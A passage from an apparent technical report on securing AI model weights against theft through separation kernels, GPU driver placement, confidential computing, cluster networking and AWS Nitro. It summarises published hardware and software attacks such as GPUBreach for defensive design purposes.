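In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) added the missing step to the OpenC910, an open-source processor core with a commercial design. Their procedure saves the program's registers to memory, clears the caches and branch predictors, and uses one new instruction to reset nearly every other storage element in the core. It then restores the registers and pads the time to 15,000 cycles. The registers must be saved first because the reset also clears the table that records where each register is, which would otherwise lose the program's data.

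In tests with seL4, the procedure closed the three channels measured and slowed programs by 1.0% on average, with no notable increase in chip area. This is good evidence that the feature would add little overhead. But the core ran at 50 MHz on a reprogrammable chip, and it uses the RISC-V instruction set, whereas GPU servers generally use x86 or Arm. A laboratory can't add the instruction to a processor it buys.

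### Whole cores or whole machines

Giving each partition its own cores removes the need to wipe them, and turning off multithreading stops two partitions from using one core at once. L1TF Reloaded shows that the kernel must also stay off a partition's cores while it handles another partition's secrets. Dedicated cores still share the last-level cache, but cache colouring can divide it. In one test, a spy program on another core recovered the pattern of a decryption key from the victim's use of that cache. Colouring hid the pattern completely.

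Ge and colleagues excluded the memory bus from their work because they thought stopping covert channels through it was probably impossible on the hardware of the time. They consider leaks through the bus unlikely when the victim's code isn't trying to leak, since an attacker can see only the amount of traffic. That is reasonable for a cloud provider whose customers want to protect themselves from each other, but it doesn't help a laboratory that has to assume a thief controls code on both sides of a partition. The code on one side can then send data to the other by varying its traffic.

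To confine a malicious partition, Ge and colleagues assume that only one partition runs at a time across all cores. On a large server, this would leave many cores idle whenever the current partition couldn't use them all. The alternative is Rushby's original arrangement of separate machines connected by a few wires, which removes every channel inside the processor. A second server without GPUs would add little to the cost of a GPU machine, so a separate machine is probably the better choice for research tooling that a thief might control.

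## Where would the GPU and its driver go?

Even if research tooling moves to a separate machine, the machine that holds the weights still needs GPUs, and a GPU must have the weights in plaintext while it computes. The driver sets up the GPU's memory and assigns its work, and the GPU reads and writes the host's memory directly. None of the INTEGRITY or PikeOS evaluations covered a GPU, so designers can't use those certificates to decide where to put one.

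### The software around a GPU

Nvidia's kernel modules run inside the host's operating system kernel, and the CUDA runtime runs inside each application. Firmware on small processors in the GPU starts the chip and manages its resources. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) identified 1,588 types of command in the interface between the driver and one of these processors, all of which the firmware has to handle safely.

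Outsiders can read only part of this code. Nvidia publishes the source of an open version of its kernel modules, but the CUDA runtime and the firmware are closed. Nvidia says the open version uses the same firmware and CUDA software as the closed one.

The open version's main module is also much smaller, at 6.3 MB compiled compared with 44 MB for the closed one, according to the blog threedots.ovh. But the closed file also contains firmware, so the difference doesn't show that the whole stack has shrunk. Even 6.3 MB is about 600 times the size of Rushby's PDP-11 kernel, which needed roughly 10 KB.

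All of these parts have to come from the same release, so a laboratory can't patch the kernel module without replacing the CUDA software its reviewers have already examined.

Nvidia patches its GPU drivers often. It issued security bulletins in October 2025, January 2026 and May 2026, according to GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA reveal more GPU driver security flaws for May 2026* (2026). For October, Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Linux GPU Display Driver* (2025) lists six flaws in the Linux driver. For May, TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports 14 across Windows and Linux, and Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) reports 15. The worst, a memory error rated 8.8 out of 10, could let an attacker run code, gain privileges and steal data.

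Cybersecurity Help nevertheless rates all the May flaws as low severity, and an attacker needs local access to use them. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a customer whose servers have no outside network connection asked whether it had to patch the worst flaw. An AI laboratory should assume that it has to patch such servers, because a thief who controls research code running on the machine already has local access.

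### Three places for the driver

| Where the driver goes | Trusted computing base for the weights | What a thief gains by taking over the driver | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the separation kernel | Kernel, driver, firmware and GPU programs | The memory of every partition | The kernel's certificate or proof no longer covers everything that runs with its privileges |
| In one partition with the GPU, behind an IOMMU | The same code, plus the IOMMU | The weights, but only that partition's permitted routes for sending them out | Other partitions can't safely share the GPU |
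| On a host that the GPU shuts out | GPU hardware, firmware and approved GPU programs | The power to stop the GPU's work, and perhaps to reorder it | Nvidia's current GPUs can't do this alone |

Linux puts the driver in the kernel, and Nvidia wrote its modules to run there. Putting the driver in a separation kernel would be the easiest option to build, but it would defeat the purpose of using one.

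The second option is to treat the GPU like any other device, with its driver in an ordinary partition and the IOMMU confining the GPU to that partition's memory. Nvidia wrote the driver for a conventional operating system, so the partition would probably have to run Linux.

This arrangement does not protect the weights from the driver. A thief who takes over the driver controls the GPU and can read whatever is in its memory. But the thief still has to get the weights out through the partition's permitted channels, which might lead only to a guard that strictly limits how much data can pass. The guard and the network driver would be in other partitions, out of the thief's reach.

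### GPUBreach

In April 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto published an attack, GPUBreach, that shows why the driver's location matters even when an IOMMU is on. The Hacker News (2026) and BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* describe the steps:

1. An ordinary CUDA program without special privileges uses Rowhammer to flip bits in the GPU's own page tables.
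2. The program can then read and write any of the GPU's memory.
3. It makes the GPU write to the driver's buffers in the host's memory. The IOMMU allows this because the driver needs the GPU to use those buffers.
4. The corrupted buffers trigger bugs in the driver, which let the attacker write to kernel memory and take full control of the host.

The IOMMU worked as intended throughout. It can limit which memory a device reaches, but it can't check whether the data the device writes there is safe for the driver to use.

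If the driver ran in its own partition, the attacker would gain control of only that partition, not the whole machine. That would be an improvement, but it would not protect the weights, which the attacker could read from step 2 onwards. A laboratory should therefore keep untrusted programs off any GPU that holds weights, wherever it puts the driver.

The attack relied on bit flips in GDDR6 memory. AI data centres mostly use GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, so the first step may not work there. The fourth step does not depend on the memory type, so any other flaw that let a program control the GPU's writes could also let it exploit the same driver bugs.

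Letting partitions take turns with a GPU is also risky. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn that a GPU's next user may be able to read data the previous one left in its memory. They also note that firmware runs below the operating system and remains when that system is reinstalled, so a thief who altered a GPU's firmware could keep access after the operator wiped the server. The safest policy is to give the weight partition its own GPUs permanently, even if they are sometimes idle.

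### Graphics drivers in aircraft

Cockpit displays need graphics chips, so aircraft makers have dealt with a smaller version of this problem, partly by making the driver do less. Vulkan SC, a 2022 version of the Vulkan graphics and compute interface for safety-critical systems, does not compile GPU programs at run time. The manufacturer must prepare them all in advance, much as an engineer fixes a separation kernel's configuration before boot.

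A driver with fewer features is easier to test to DO-178C Level A, although Level A testing is not designed to find leaks between partitions. Most AI software for Nvidia GPUs depends on CUDA, so a laboratory could more easily copy the idea of fixing GPU programs in advance than use an avionics driver.

### Confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell

Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and the later Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200, have a confidential computing mode that protects them from the host. They rely on a trusted execution environment on the main processor, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects a whole virtual machine. The GPU driver runs inside that virtual machine. Gu and colleagues reconstructed how the H100 version works:

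1. At start-up, the GPU checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware.
2. The driver and the GPU agree on a secret, from which they derive encryption keys.
3. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings with a key derived from a secret fused into the chip. Software in the virtual machine compares the report with values that Nvidia publishes. This check is called attestation.
4. The virtual machine encrypts data for the GPU and puts it in an ordinary memory buffer. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.

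A firewall on the GPU keeps the host out of the protected region and hides most of the control registers. When Gu and colleagues read 4.2 million register locations from the host in normal mode, about 333,000 returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did. Nvidia has not documented what most of these 1,042 registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether they are harmless.

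The GPU also enforces a small information-flow policy. Once a compute engine has used protected memory, the hardware blocks it from memory outside the protected region, and the engines that copy data out of that region encrypt it first. A malicious GPU program therefore can't simply write plaintext weights into the host's memory.

But the driver in the virtual machine holds the keys, so a thief who took over the driver could decrypt whatever the GPU sent back. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) raises a similar concern about treating a whole virtual machine as the protected region, because the region then includes the operating system and all its services.

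A separation kernel inside the virtual machine could move network and storage software out of the driver's partition, but the driver would stay in the trusted computing base because it has to hold the keys.

The H100 has other gaps. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that it does not encrypt its own memory or NVLink, the connection between GPUs, but that Blackwell encrypts both. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's driver encrypted the contents of its commands but left their headers readable by the host. Someone who controlled the host could follow the GPU's activity and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The duration of some transfers also revealed their size. These leaks would not reveal the weights directly, but malicious code in the virtual machine could use them as covert channels to the host.

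### What confidential mode costs

Confidential mode is cheap if engineers tune the software for it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* compared the same server, with eight B200 GPUs, in confidential and normal modes. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports these slowdowns:

| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| One GPU, with tuned software | Under 1% |
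| Text generation on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Text generation on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| One GPU, with unmodified software | 35–39% |

The company Confidential.ai ran these tests, and Nvidia reports a similar result for well-configured systems. Both companies probably benefit from low figures, but the paired comparison is a sound method. The comparison measured only speed, not whether the protection works.

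Most of the avoidable slowdown in confidential mode comes from sending the GPU many small jobs, because the encrypted command path adds about 12 microseconds to each. In a test program that imitated text generation, each step involved about 181 jobs. When the program sent them one by one, a step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. When it recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as one job, the slowdown fell to 4%. Training slows down more because the GPUs have to encrypt the large amounts of data they exchange. These figures don't cover links between GPUs in different machines.

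Researchers would also lose some tools. Nvidia disables detailed timing and profiling of GPU programs in confidential mode, since both could leak protected data. An engineer trying to find out why a program was slow would have to do so elsewhere, perhaps with a less valuable model.

### Attacks on protected virtual machines

An attacker who controls the host can also target the processor's trusted execution environment. Gu and colleagues cite 12 papers on security flaws in the AMD and Intel versions, six of them from 2025 or 2026.

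BadRAM and RMPocalypse, both from 2025, attacked AMD's rules on who may write to which memory. BadRAM made two addresses lead to the same memory, so an attacker could avoid a check on one address by using the other. RMPocalypse exploited a period during start-up when the table that enforces the rules is not yet fully protected. An attacker who gets past these rules can tamper with the virtual machine, which could expose everything inside it, including the weights.

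The other four attacks infer secrets from what the host can observe. CounterSEVeillance, on AMD, and TELESCOPE, on Intel, used the processor's performance counters, which count events such as completed instructions. TDXploit interrupted an Intel virtual machine after each instruction and watched the cache. Heracles made AMD's hardware encrypt data the attacker had chosen, which helped reveal the contents of other encrypted memory. Attacks like these tend to be slow, so, like VMScape, they mainly threaten keys.

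Chip makers can fix many such flaws with firmware or microcode updates, but these conflict with certification in the same way kernel patches do. Physical attacks are harder to deal with, because Nvidia's threat model excludes them and the attacker in the SL5 draft might bribe someone with access to the machine.

### A GPU that shuts out the host

The SL5 draft proposes removing the host from the trusted computing base. Its control SC-49 requires AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) in a Weight Enclave to block the host from memory that holds sensitive data. The accelerator must control this setting so that even someone with full control of the host can't change it. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell doesn't meet this requirement because its memory isolation depends on the main processor's trusted execution environment.

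Other controls in the draft cover the data path. The accelerator keeps its keys in a secure component that the host can't read, and it accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer, whatever the host requests. When encrypted weights arrive, the accelerator cuts off the host's access to the memory involved before decrypting them, and it encrypts any output before restoring access. A thief who took over the driver would see only encrypted data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the host in such a design as a router.

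Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, takes this approach. According to Thiergart and colleagues, it leaves the main processor out of the trusted computing base, and the chip controls the isolation of its own memory. Ascend-CC is good evidence that the approach is technically possible, though as a research design it has not faced the years of attacks that a commercial product would.

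A host that is shut out can still choose what the GPU runs. Control SI-7(15) therefore requires accelerators to check a signature on all code before running it, including the small programs for individual operations such as multiplying matrices. A thief could still run signed operations in a harmful order, which the draft calls a composition attack.

Suppose a laboratory has signed one operation that copies a block of GPU memory into an output buffer and another that sends the buffer to the user. Text generation needs both. A thief who controlled the host and had a user account could use the first operation to copy a block of weights and the second to send it to that account as if it were an answer. Both operations would have valid signatures.

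Thiergart and colleagues suggest two defences. The accelerator's firmware could check that operations run in an approved sequence, as Ascend-CC's does. Alternatively, a laboratory could allow only "fused kernels", GPU programs that each combine many operations (unrelated to operating system kernels), after verifying that they can't leak data alone or in combination. The second defence doesn't need the chip maker's help, but it takes more work from the laboratory.

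Both defences suit software that does the same thing every time. A program that generates text with a trained model repeats nearly the same steps for each token, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that one well-designed program could serve many models without frequent changes. The recorded steps that made confidential mode faster are also fixed sequences, so the same engineering might improve both speed and security.

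Interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, is much harder to fit in. A researcher may want to copy out a different set of internal values every hour, and each new sequence would need approval. The draft lists this as an open question, along with whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Chip makers need years to add such features, so Thiergart and colleagues advise laboratories to get involved while new chips are still being designed. Until those chips exist, a laboratory has to count the GPU driver as part of the code that handles its weights.

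## Can partition guarantees extend across a cluster of machines?

Training a frontier model takes thousands of servers, which hold the weights in plaintext and constantly exchange data. A separation kernel controls only the machine it runs on, so its guarantee ends at the network port. Engineers have extended the guarantee across small networks with modest speeds and fixed schedules. Much of their method fails on the fast network inside an AI cluster, but the method would suit the slower link between the cluster and the outside world.

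### Past the network port

Suppose partition W1 on machine 1 holds some of a model's weights. On machine 2, partition W2 holds the rest, and partition T2 runs research tooling. The flow policy lets W1 send data to W2 but not to T2. The kernel on machine 1 can't control which partition on machine 2 receives the data, or even check that the computer at the other end of the cable is machine 2. To extend the policy across both machines, an engineer has to add identity checks, encryption, fixed timing and a shared configuration.

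Each machine needs an identity that the others can check. Otherwise, a thief could plug in a computer that posed as one of the cluster's machines but ran no separation kernel. Each machine could sign a report on the kernel and configuration it started with, much as an Nvidia GPU does in attestation.

Each permitted channel also needs its own encryption key, so that a network driver or switch that handles W1's data can't read it. Boettcher and colleagues call this cryptographic separation.

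Encryption does not hide when a message was sent. If malicious code in W1 either sent a message or stayed silent in each millisecond, anyone watching the cable could read 1,000 bits per second. To close this channel, the network software has to send messages of a fixed size at fixed times, with dummy messages when W1 has nothing to send.

Finally, the machines' configurations have to agree. If machine 1's file puts W1's data on channel 7 and machine 2's file delivers channel 7 to T2, the weights would reach the research tooling, even though each file looks valid on its own and each kernel enforces its own file correctly.

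### The Partitioning Communication System

The Partitioning Communication System (PCS) was an early attempt to provide these additions. Beckwith and Vanfleet, in *High-Assurance Security/Safety on HPEC Systems*, presented it in 2004 as a way to link MILS machines into a group, which they called an enclave. It is middleware, meaning software that runs between the kernel and the applications. A system of this kind could handle W1's message as follows:

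1. W1 writes the message to a port, and the kernel passes it to the PCS. The flow policy gives W1 no other route to the network.
2. The PCS encrypts the message with the channel's key and adds a code that would reveal tampering.
3. The network driver sends the result. A malicious driver could drop or delay the message, but could not read or forge it.
4. The PCS on machine 2 checks the code, decrypts the message and delivers it to W2.

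The driver and the switches therefore don't need to be trusted with secrets, but the PCS on every machine does. Beckwith and Vanfleet wanted designers to verify the PCS, like the kernel, with formal methods.

They also wanted the PCS to be fast. It used "zero-copy" transfers, which send a message without copying it between memory buffers, and their slides show it running over RapidIO, a link between processors in embedded computers. They claimed that a MILS design would not compromise high-speed transfers, but the slides give no measurements.

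A related patent, *System and method for accessing information resources using cryptographic authorization permits*, describes a system in which a partition's use of a channel depends on signed permits, and the signing authorities can be independent of each other. If a laboratory required signatures from two independent authorities, a thief who corrupted only one could not open a new channel to the weights.

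### D-MILS

From 2012 to 2015, the European project D-MILS ("distributed MILS"), led by an industry consortium called The Open Group, built a platform that spread one flow policy over several machines. Each machine ran a commercial separation kernel, LynxSecure, and a MILS network system, and Time-Triggered Ethernet connected the machines (Rueß and Tonetta, 2015, *Distributed MILS (D-MILS) Specification, Analysis, Deployment, and Assurance of Distributed Critical Systems*).

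On ordinary Ethernet, a message can wait in a switch behind other traffic, so its delay depends on what other machines are sending. Time-Triggered Ethernet synchronises the clocks of the machines and switches and gives each critical message a fixed moment in a repeating schedule, like a partition's window in a major frame. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *TTTECH Aerospace technology chosen for Honeywell next-generation flight management system* (2025), the same cable can also carry ordinary and rate-limited traffic without interference. The technology is in service on the Boeing 787 and Airbus A220.

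A fixed slot does not remove every timing channel. If a switch gave W1's empty slots to ordinary traffic, that traffic would move faster whenever W1 sent nothing. This is the same leak as when partition A receives B's unused time. To prevent it, W1's machine would still have to fill its empty slots with dummy messages.

D-MILS addressed inconsistency between configurations by generating them all from one model. D-MILS's *D5.2 Configuration Compiler* (2014) describes a program that takes a description of the whole system and an inventory of the hardware, searches for a workable way to assign components to machines and schedule them, and then produces settings for the kernels and the network together. D-MILS's *Project Reports* outlines a separate method that rebuilds the model from the finished configuration files and compares it with the original, which would catch the channel 7 mistake.

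The project's verification tools checked the design. In one example, a user gives commands to a high-security component and a low-security one, and has to switch the system to "high" before giving a secret command. The engineer writes down what each component assumes and guarantees, and the tools try to prove that no secret command reaches the low-security component. Rueß and Tonetta name scalability as the main problem with this type of checking. The proof also doesn't cover whether the kernels and the network enforce the design, which needs a separate argument.

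By 2015, the platform worked, and the partners were building two demonstrators. One was a small electricity grid whose members negotiate how much energy they will use and supply, and the other was a voice service for air traffic controllers. DeLong and Rudina report that the grid study showed D-MILS was suitable for reasoning about security requirements. That result is useful, but it doesn't show that the platform resists attack. The project had explicitly excluded vulnerability assessment and the prevention of unauthorised changes from its work on the configuration tools. Someone planning to steal weights would probably start by trying to change the configuration.

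### CITADEL

D-MILS fixed its configuration before start-up, as INTEGRITY-178B does. DeLong and Rudina explain that designers inherited this rule from aviation safety, where they believed that only a static system could be understood well enough to trust. But a static system can't adapt when a machine breaks, and a later European project, CITADEL, tried to remove the restriction.

CITADEL's platform monitors itself and can change its partitions and channels while running. It uses time-sensitive networking, another form of scheduled Ethernet. A second policy governs which changes the software may make, and a mechanism checks each request against it. The designers also need to prove that a change leaves the rest of the configuration unchanged. DeLong and Rudina consider this feasible with established methods if engineers have already analysed the static system thoroughly.

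The drawback of an adaptive platform is its larger trusted computing base. Unlike INTEGRITY-178B, the platform has a function for adding routes, so a thief would target the software that decides when to use that function.

### Inside an AI cluster

These projects worked at a much smaller scale than an AI laboratory. The D-MILS partners illustrated their platform with two machines. A large passenger aircraft has a network of around 5 switches and 100 nodes, according to Lynx's *Time-Sensitive Networking for Aerospace & Defense*. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI networks have to scale to tens of thousands of accelerators. With eight GPUs in each server, 20,000 GPUs need 2,500 servers.

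Aircraft networks are also much slower, typically running at 1 Gbit/s or less, while the network port for a single GPU commonly runs at 400 Gbit/s. Eight such ports give one server 3.2 Tbit/s, or 400 GB per second. If a processor core could encrypt 5 GB per second, a PCS running in software would need 80 cores just for outgoing data. At this speed, a mistake in the flow policy could let one server send out a terabyte of weights in 2.5 seconds.

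Clusters reach these speeds through remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without the other's processor taking part. If machine 1 wants to read data from W2, the steps are roughly:

1. Software in W2 registers a region of its memory with machine 2's network card, which issues a key for that region.
2. W2 sends the region's address and key to machine 1.
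3. Machine 1's network card sends a read request with the address and key.
4. Machine 2's network card checks the key, copies the data out of memory and sends it back.

The kernel on machine 2 can control the registration but not the reads that follow, which use no port and can happen outside W2's time window. This breaks the MILS requirement that the enforcement mechanism check every message. An IOMMU still limits which memory the card can reach, but it can't identify the remote machine that asked for the data. Access control for remote requests therefore depends on the network card and its firmware, so both join the trusted computing base. A thief who took over the program on machine 1 would get its keys and could read everything W2 had opened to it.

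A laboratory could reduce this risk by giving the weight partition its own network cards, as well as its own GPUs, and letting no other partition use them. The cards could also encrypt the traffic, which would spare the processor that work but require even more trust in the cards.

Fixed schedules also don't carry over to a cluster. Guo and Tomlinson describe traffic that arrives in very short bursts as GPUs combine their results, and hardware that fails daily or even hourly. A single failure can halt a training run that lasts weeks. If every failure meant halting the machines and loading new configurations, as on INTEGRITY-178B, the cluster would do little training.

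| Assumption in D-MILS | In an AI cluster | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers fix every time slot in advance | Bursts of traffic and frequent failures | Not inside the cluster |
| Engineers fix every route in advance | Other machines take over from broken ones | Yes, if the policy lists spare machines from the start |
| The network has few machines | Thousands of servers | No |
| Trusted software can handle every message | RDMA at hundreds of gigabits per second | No, the hardware has to do it |
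| Each machine has an identity that others can check | The same need | Yes |
| One policy covers every machine | The same need | Yes, if engineers simplify it |

### Treating the cluster as one partition

The policy can be simple even for a large cluster. A network of $n$ machines has $n(n-1)$ possible one-way links, which is 9,900 for 100 machines and about 6.2 million for 2,500. But the machines that hold one model all protect the same secret, so a laboratory gains little by hiding the timing of their traffic from each other. It could treat all their weight partitions as a single partition whose members may exchange data freely, with a guard on the only way out.

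Scheduled traffic would then be needed only at the guard. Time-Triggered Ethernet could easily carry a constant stream at the 250 kbit/s outbound cap calculated earlier. The large partition would need its own switches, because software outside it could otherwise detect congestion caused by software inside.

The weakness of this design is that a thief needs only one of the machines. If each machine had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least one would be:

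$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{n}$$

This is about 1% for 100 machines and 22% for 2,500. Machines that run the same kernel also share its flaws, so a thief who could break into one could probably break into many. The guard and the cap would have to keep working even if many machines were compromised.

### What NIST and the SL5 draft ask for

Guo and Tomlinson's draft NIST SP 800-239 (July 2026) divides a data centre into computing, storage, access and management zones. The access zone connects the others to the outside world, and the draft mentions that some high-security sites could limit the rate of traffic through its gateways. It recommends "zero trust", under which every user, device and program has to prove its identity and its right to make each request. RDMA fits this poorly because a single key allows many reads of a memory region. The draft doesn't resolve this conflict or set a rule for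 encrypting links between accelerators. It is a threat analysis meant to prepare for later guidelines, so a laboratory couldn't use it as a standard to build to.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is stricter. It calls for encrypted links between accelerators, which would protect the weights from someone who tapped a cable or took over a switch. It also keeps each Weight Enclave within one facility. Guo and Tomlinson's analysis supports that rule. They warn that when a laboratory trains one model in several data centres, attackers could intercept traffic or insert themselves between sites. However, companies have strong reasons to use several sites, including limits on power and cooling at each site. Microsoft already connects some data centres with dedicated fibre for training.

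Carrying large transfers on encrypted physical media, as the draft proposes, can still provide high average bandwidth. A courier who takes an hour to deliver one terabyte averages 2.2 Gbit/s, almost 9,000 times the 250 kbit/s cap. But couriers can't support training across several sites, because the machines have to exchange results continuously.

### Evidence at cluster speed

The D-MILS results can't show that partition guarantees would hold across a cluster. A convincing speed test would run the same training job on several hundred servers, with identity checks and encryption switched on and then off. The 10–13% slowdown for training on one Blackwell server suggests a cluster could also slow down substantially, but the links between servers might behave differently.

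A security test could borrow from HACMS by giving attackers the design documents and control of one machine that runs research tooling. The testers would put a random string in a weight partition on another machine and see whether the attackers could recover any of it. A harder version would also give the attackers control of a switch or of a network card's firmware.

Engineers would also need to measure covert channels between machines while a busy training job shared the network. Ge and colleagues made such measurements between partitions on one processor. Engineers would then have to remove machines during the job, let the cluster recover, and, after each change, reconstruct the flow policy from the live settings and compare it with the intended one. D-MILS made that comparison for kernels and a scheduled network. A cluster would also need it for GPUs, network cards and switches, and the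 check would have to finish before the next machine failed.

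## How close do AWS Nitro and other cloud hypervisors come?

Cloud companies already separate customers' software across far more machines than D-MILS tried to cover. Amazon Web Services (AWS) seems to have come closest to a separation kernel. Since June 2026, its newest servers have run a small isolation layer that Amazon describes as a separation kernel, and its engineers have proved much of the layer's code correct. But AWS designed the layer to protect customers from each other and from AWS staff, so it does little to control what a laboratory's own machines send one another.

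### Separate computers inside the server

In a conventional cloud server, one privileged compartment manages the hardware and runs the device drivers. AWS notes that this compartment is called "dom0" in the Xen hypervisor and the "parent partition" in Microsoft's Hyper-V. The compartment is part of the trusted computing base of every customer on the server.

AWS moved most of that software onto other computers. Its Nitro System, launched in 2017, underlies all the modern virtual machines that AWS rents out through EC2. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, each server contains one or more Nitro Cards, which have their own processors and firmware and connect to the main board through its expansion bus. Some cards handle network traffic and others storage. The cards also encrypt the data, and the keys exist in plaintext only in the cards' own memory.

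AWS's management systems can reach the server only through the primary card, the Nitro Controller, which authenticates and logs every command. AWS reports a proof that the code for reading these commands has no memory errors, whatever data arrives from the network.

Nitro's use of separate cards is close to Rushby's starting point of separate machines joined by a few wires. A flaw like those in IPnet would give an attacker control of a card, but not of the processor that runs the customer's programs. However, a network card receives the customer's data before encrypting it, so the card is still trusted with any data the customer has not already encrypted.

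A security chip on the main board stops the main processors from rewriting the server's firmware. It also holds those processors in reset at start-up until the Controller has checked the firmware. Without this chip, a customer who rented a whole server could leave altered firmware for the next one.

The hypervisor on the main processors then has little left to do. It divides up memory and cores, assigns devices such as GPUs to virtual machines, and carries out the Controller's commands. It has no network stack, general-purpose file system, peripheral drivers or shell. Nobody at AWS can log in to it, and AWS says that none of the permitted maintenance commands can read customers' data. The drawback is that engineers can't investigate a rare fault on the server where it happened, so they have to reproduce it on separate test hardware with the customer's help.

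### Dedicated cores

Most EC2 virtual machines keep the same cores and memory for as long as they run on a server. For example, a c5.4xlarge machine gets eight whole cores and 32 GiB of memory, according to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*. No other customer's software runs on those cores, so it can't leave or find traces in the cores' private caches. Ge and colleagues needed wiping and padding to get a similar result on shared cores.

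One exception is the cheaper "burstable" machine types, where customers take turns on a core and the hypervisor clears it between them. Some smaller machines also share the last-level cache with others. On a typical Intel server with two processors, a customer can avoid sharing the cache by renting at least half the server. Customers can also pay to have a server to themselves.

A laboratory that rented whole servers would therefore share no processor with other customers. Its own virtual machines on the same server would still share the memory bus, so the covert channel through the bus would remain.

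### Nitro Enclaves

A customer can also split one of its own virtual machines. The original machine, called the parent, gives up at least one core and a fixed amount of memory, which the hypervisor uses to build a second, isolated virtual machine called an enclave. The enclave's main restrictions include no remote login and no permanent storage (Wilson 2026, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*). It communicates with its parent through a local socket (Linux kernel documentation, *Nitro Enclaves*). It can also prove which code it is running, so a key server can release a key only to approved code.

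A Nitro enclave is the closest thing in EC2 to a MILS design with two partitions and one channel. A laboratory could keep its decryption keys in an enclave, but it could not run a large model there at a useful speed, because an enclave gets only CPU cores and memory from its parent instance, not a GPU.

*A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), from the security company Trail of Bits, warns that the parent instance can attack its enclave, and gives advice on the socket that connects them, clocks, random numbers and side channels. It also treats the enclave as a single zone of trust, so a flaw in one program could expose everything inside. The enclave's owner also has to trust the hypervisor.

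### NCC Group's review

AWS hired the security company NCC Group in late 2022 to review the Nitro System. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German version of the report, assessed seven claims:

1. AWS staff have no way to log in to a server.
2. Management commands can't reach customers' content.
3. Staff can't read content in a server's own storage or in encrypted storage volumes.
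4. Staff can't read encrypted network traffic.
5. Every management command requires authentication and authorisation.
6. AWS logs every use of these commands.
7. Servers run only tested and signed software, and staff can't install code on them directly.

Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supports all seven. They judged that a malicious insider could do about as much damage as a minor hardware failure. The insider might interrupt some customers' machines but could not read their data. Quotas would limit how many machines a single misuse could affect.

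The method was much weaker than a Common Criteria evaluation at EAL5. Redford and Kuan interviewed senior Nitro engineers and read AWS's design documents. They did not examine the code in detail or test anything, and they couldn't guarantee that the real system matched the design. The scope excluded the hypervisor, the cards and their firmware, and physical security. Wilson, an AWS vice-president, tells customers that the review affirmed "all Nitro System security claims", but it covered only seven claims about the design. The review is decent evidence that AWS did not plan a way in for its staff, but hardly any evidence about bugs that an outside attacker could use.

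### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS has since worked on part of what NCC Group left out. It announced the Nitro Isolation Engine in December 2025 and released it in June 2026 on every virtual machine type that uses Graviton5, its newest Arm processor. The first of these types were M9g and M9gd.

Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes the engine as a separation kernel and credits Rushby with the idea. The older hypervisor still creates, schedules and moves virtual machines, but it no longer has the privilege to access their memory. It must send requests to the engine, a much smaller program running beneath it, which checks each one. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, explains that the engine controls the second set of page tables, which determine the physical memory each virtual machine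 can reach.

A thief who takes over the hypervisor could ask the engine to map a page of a customer's memory into the thief's own virtual machine. The engine should refuse, because the page belongs to someone else, but the thief could still stop the customer's virtual machine or deny it processor time.

AWS's engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of the programming language Rust and verified it in Isabelle/HOL, the tool behind the seL4 proofs. The models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to 330,000 by June. Each verified operation has a contract that describes the state of the machine before and after it runs. For example, if the engine receives a request to switch on a virtual processor that is already running, the contract requires it to return a particular error and change nothing else. The proof also shows that each operation finishes and never reads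 outside its memory.

A separate confidentiality proof, based on a form of noninterference, shows that no verified operation reveals a virtual machine's private state to an observer, except through flows that the model explicitly permits. Some exceptions are unavoidable, since a virtual machine that requests a service reveals the request.

Four limits matter to a laboratory:

- **Coverage.** According to Chong, Dockins and colleagues, the engineers who presented the proof at a 2026 conference, it covers the core operations for managing virtual machines and some error handling. It does not yet cover the management of PCI devices, the category that includes most GPUs, or virtual interrupts.
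- **Assumptions.** Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, states that the proofs assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. On two processor families, seL4's developers have removed the equivalent assumption about their compiler.
- **Many cores.** seL4's proofs apply to one core, whereas AWS had to deal with up to 192. Mulligan reports that the engineers verified the locks that coordinate the cores with two other tools, Iris and Verus. The complete argument therefore depends on combining results from different tools correctly.
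- **Timing.** The confidentiality theorem is about the state of virtual machines, not how long operations take. AWS relies on dedicated cores to deal with timing.

Outsiders have not yet confirmed the proof. InfoQ (2026) reported in January that AWS would let customers review the code and proofs, and in June Saidi still described this as a plan.

### Google, Microsoft and an earlier proof

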